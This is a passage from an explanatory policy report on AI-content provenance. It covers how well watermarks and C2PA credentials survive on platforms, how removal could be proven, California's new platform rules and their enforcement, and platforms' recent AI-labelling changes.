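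The audits suggest that platforms can do better. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI content in the second audit than in the first, and Google attached credentials more consistently. A Google spokesperson had told The Washington Post that adoption would take time, but Brendan Quinn, the managing director of IPTC, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. IPTC promotes metadata standards, so Quinn has an interest in their adoption, but his view would help a prosecutor who had to show that keeping credentials was "technically feasible".

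The improvement came before California's platform duties, so it is not evidence that a ban works. Platforms may have been preparing for new laws, reacting to bad publicity or finishing work they had already planned. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's Act, concluded from the second audit that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The results do show that the companies had not fully kept those commitments, but no upload test has yet measured whether they would obey a law more reliably.

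### How well marks survive processing and attack

Visible marks on AI video have been easy to remove. OpenAI put a Sora logo on its videos, but Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that within a week of the release, people were sharing removal tutorials on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks fake videos online, said some removal tools left almost no trace, especially on simple videos.

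In *OpenAI's Sora*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports testing one free online tool, which took about four minutes to produce a copy without the logo. A single test can't establish how often such tools work, but it shows that a person could remove the logo without money or technical skill.

The evidence on invisible watermarks is weaker because much of it comes from legislators and their staff rather than from measurements. In April 2026, staff wrote in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) that screenshots, compression and image editors can strip watermarks "relatively easily". This claim is hard to interpret because it covers visible and invisible watermarks together. A screenshot does not remove a visible logo, so the claim about screenshots can only apply to invisible watermarks.

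Senator Josh Becker was more careful two months later, saying in his statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that *some* marking methods could not yet withstand deliberate attacks or changes such as compression, added noise and conversion to another file type. Legislators also acknowledged in the bill's findings that "AI provenance technology is still developing", according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

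These statements seem to conflict with imgkey's rule of thumb that invisible watermarks survive re-encoding, but both could be right because methods differ.

A watermark's survival rate means little without the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 have a watermark. After compression, its detector recognises 90% of the watermarked pictures, or 9,000. It also wrongly reports a watermark in one of every 1,000 unwatermarked pictures, which adds 990 false alarms. About 10% of the pictures it flags would therefore have no watermark. Engineers can make a detector more sensitive to damaged marks, but this usually causes more false alarms.

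The kind of damage matters as much as the rate. A watermark that survives compression but not a deliberate attack would still solve much of the problem with platforms, whose software isn't designed to remove it, but would do little against someone who wants to remove it.

### Proving that a mark existed and who removed it

An AI-generated image may have no mark because the generator never added one, because software dropped it, or because someone deliberately removed it. The image often looks the same in all three cases.

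Marks are often missing from the start. When The Washington Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor a Content Credential. An anonymous user's tests, described in the forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, suggested that ordinary Sora downloads included a credential only if they lacked the visible logo, although OpenAI had said that all Sora videos included one. These are one person's results, and OpenAI may have changed its system since, but they show why a missing credential is not proof that somebody deleted it.

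A photographer can usually prove that her name was once attached, because she can compare her original file with the stripped copy. Proving the same for an AI-generated picture may require help from the company that made the generator. If an invisible watermark survives, the company can confirm that the picture came from its system, and its records may show that the system attached a credential. Without a surviving watermark, a fingerprint match or another copy of the file, it may be impossible to connect the picture to those records.

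Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated is a poor substitute for provenance information. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a NewsGuard test in which ChatGPT missed 7.5% of Sora videos even when the visible watermark was intact. Grok missed 30%, and only Gemini identified all of them. The 92% failure rate in the headline seems to be for ChatGPT on videos without the watermark. A warning that the chatbot could not detect AI content appeared in only 2.5% of tests for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok. Newer models may do better, but a confident answer from a chatbot would still be weak evidence in court.

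Finding the person responsible is harder still. Suppose a user saves the AI picture of the flooded street without its credential and posts it on one platform. A second person posts a screenshot of it on another platform, which compresses the image. An investigator who finds the last copy has two people and two companies to consider. To determine whether the first platform removed the credential, the investigator would need the original upload, but the platform may have kept only a resized version.

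A test upload avoids this problem because the tester knows what the file originally contained. A public lawyer in California could upload 1,000 files with valid credentials, download them again and count how many credentials survived. This would show the platform's general practice, though not what happened to any particular picture. If the lawyer sent the results to the platform and nothing changed, the platform could hardly deny knowing about the loss. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators need to carry out regular audits, and both could use this method.

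If platforms stopped dropping marks, a missing mark would be stronger evidence that a user had deliberately removed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 unmarked AI pictures are in circulation. Platforms dropped the marks from 600, another 300 never had any, and users deliberately stripped the other 100. An unmarked picture picked at random has a 10% chance of having been deliberately stripped. If platforms had kept the marks, only 400 unmarked pictures would remain, and the chance would rise to 25%. That is far from proof, but a rule for platforms could help with cases against individuals.

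### The enforcement record so far

California's platform ban has no enforcement record because it is not yet in force. The Act's duties for AI companies began in August 2026, but no case under them seems to have been widely reported by early December, perhaps partly because the legislature rewrote those duties in September.

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case shows that the state is willing to sue a leading AI company, but it concerns cybersecurity incidents, not missing marks, so it gives little indication of how much time Bonta's office will spend on deleted metadata.

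People may also misunderstand what California has banned. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarised one of the new laws as "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), restricts only large online platforms. Someone who reads only the summary might think it illegal to crop a label off a picture. That mistake could discourage a cautious person from removing a mark, but probably not someone who plans to deceive people.

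China's broader ban has been in force for more than a year, so it is a better place to look for results. Large numbers of deleted posts or closed accounts would not show that marks were surviving more often, because a post can lack a label for any of the three reasons above, and regulators can punish an uploader for failing to declare AI content without finding out which one applies. A better test would repeat the same uploads at regular intervals on Chinese services such as Douyin and WeChat. The Washington Post and Indicator tested neither service.

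Section 1202, which dates from 1998, has the longest record. Crusey counted at least 330 judicial opinions from 2020 to 2024, but that count does not show how many names stayed on pictures, and a case that produces an opinion may still be dismissed. Known awards vary too widely to suggest a typical amount, from the $5,000 that Gregory Mango won against BuzzFeed to $28.79 million in the Texas case about marketing emails.

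Section 1202 does not seem to have changed how platforms handle metadata. IPTC found social media sites still dropping metadata fields in 2016, when the law was 18 years old, which suggests that large penalties may not be enough to make a ban work. Part of the reason may be that plaintiffs must prove a link between the removal and infringement, which the photographers in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* could not do. Judging only by its wording, California's platform rule may have more effect because it requires no such link.

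### What platforms have announced before January 2027

Several large platforms changed how they label AI content in the second half of 2026. Instagram, which already required users to label realistic AI images and videos, announced on 2 December that it would stop recommending posts that creators had failed to label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Instagram admitted that its detection "may not always get this right" and will let creators ask for a review.

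Facebook introduced the same limit that day and added a penalty for repeat offenders, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). It will notify creators when it limits a post, and they can restore the post's reach by disclosing the use of AI or winning a review. If they repeatedly fail to label AI posts, Facebook will restrict their whole profile or page.

Other platforms have taken different steps:

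- X is testing labels that explain why its automated system flagged a post, which should make mistakes easier to challenge (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).
- YouTube began labelling AI-generated music in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).
- TikTok said in July that it was expanding its detection of AI content and joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

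These changes could help viewers, but most of them don't do what California will require of large platforms, which is to show users the provenance data that comes with a picture and not knowingly strip it. A label based on the uploader's disclosure or the platform's own guess neither shows that data nor preserves it, so a platform could label every AI picture correctly and still delete every credential.

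TikTok's new role in C2PA is more relevant, but membership is weak evidence that a platform keeps credentials attached. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already on the steering committee when The Washington Post found that none of the platforms it tested kept the credential. The timing of the announcements also does not show that California's law caused them, since the EU, India and South Korea have introduced their own labelling rules.

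### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

A legal duty to keep marks attached is most likely to work against accidental loss on large platforms. There are few such platforms, their owners are easy to identify, and anyone can measure their losses with test uploads. One change to a platform's software could protect millions of files. The 2025 upload test supports the claim that platforms were causing losses. The claim that a duty would reduce those losses is an inference from the small number of companies and their ability to change their own systems.

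Even perfect compliance can preserve only the credentials that are still attached when pictures reach a platform. If 1,000 AI pictures arrive and 700 have credentials, tracing the origin of the other 300 may require a stored record that the platform can find or a surviving watermark that its software can read.

A penalty seems unlikely, however, to stop many anonymous users from deliberately removing marks, because it is hard to prove removal and to find the user. The Sora tutorials and the four-minute test show that people could easily remove a visible mark, but not how many did so to deceive or whether a penalty would have stopped them.

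A ban on removal services might do more, since a business that advertises to the public is easier to find than its customers. China already bans such services, and the proposed federal AI Labeling Act would ban them in the United States. Closing a popular website could make removal less convenient for casual users, but a determined user could still use a service abroad, run removal software at home or choose a generator that adds no marks.

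Platforms can also limit a post's reach without knowing who posted it. If someone strips the credential from the picture of the flooded street and posts it on Facebook without a label, Facebook can stop recommending it. But Facebook must first recognise the picture as AI-generated, and in Indicator's second audit Instagram, which Meta also owns, failed to label 90 of 105 AI images. If Meta makes its detection more aggressive, it may also limit the reach of photographers whose work is real.
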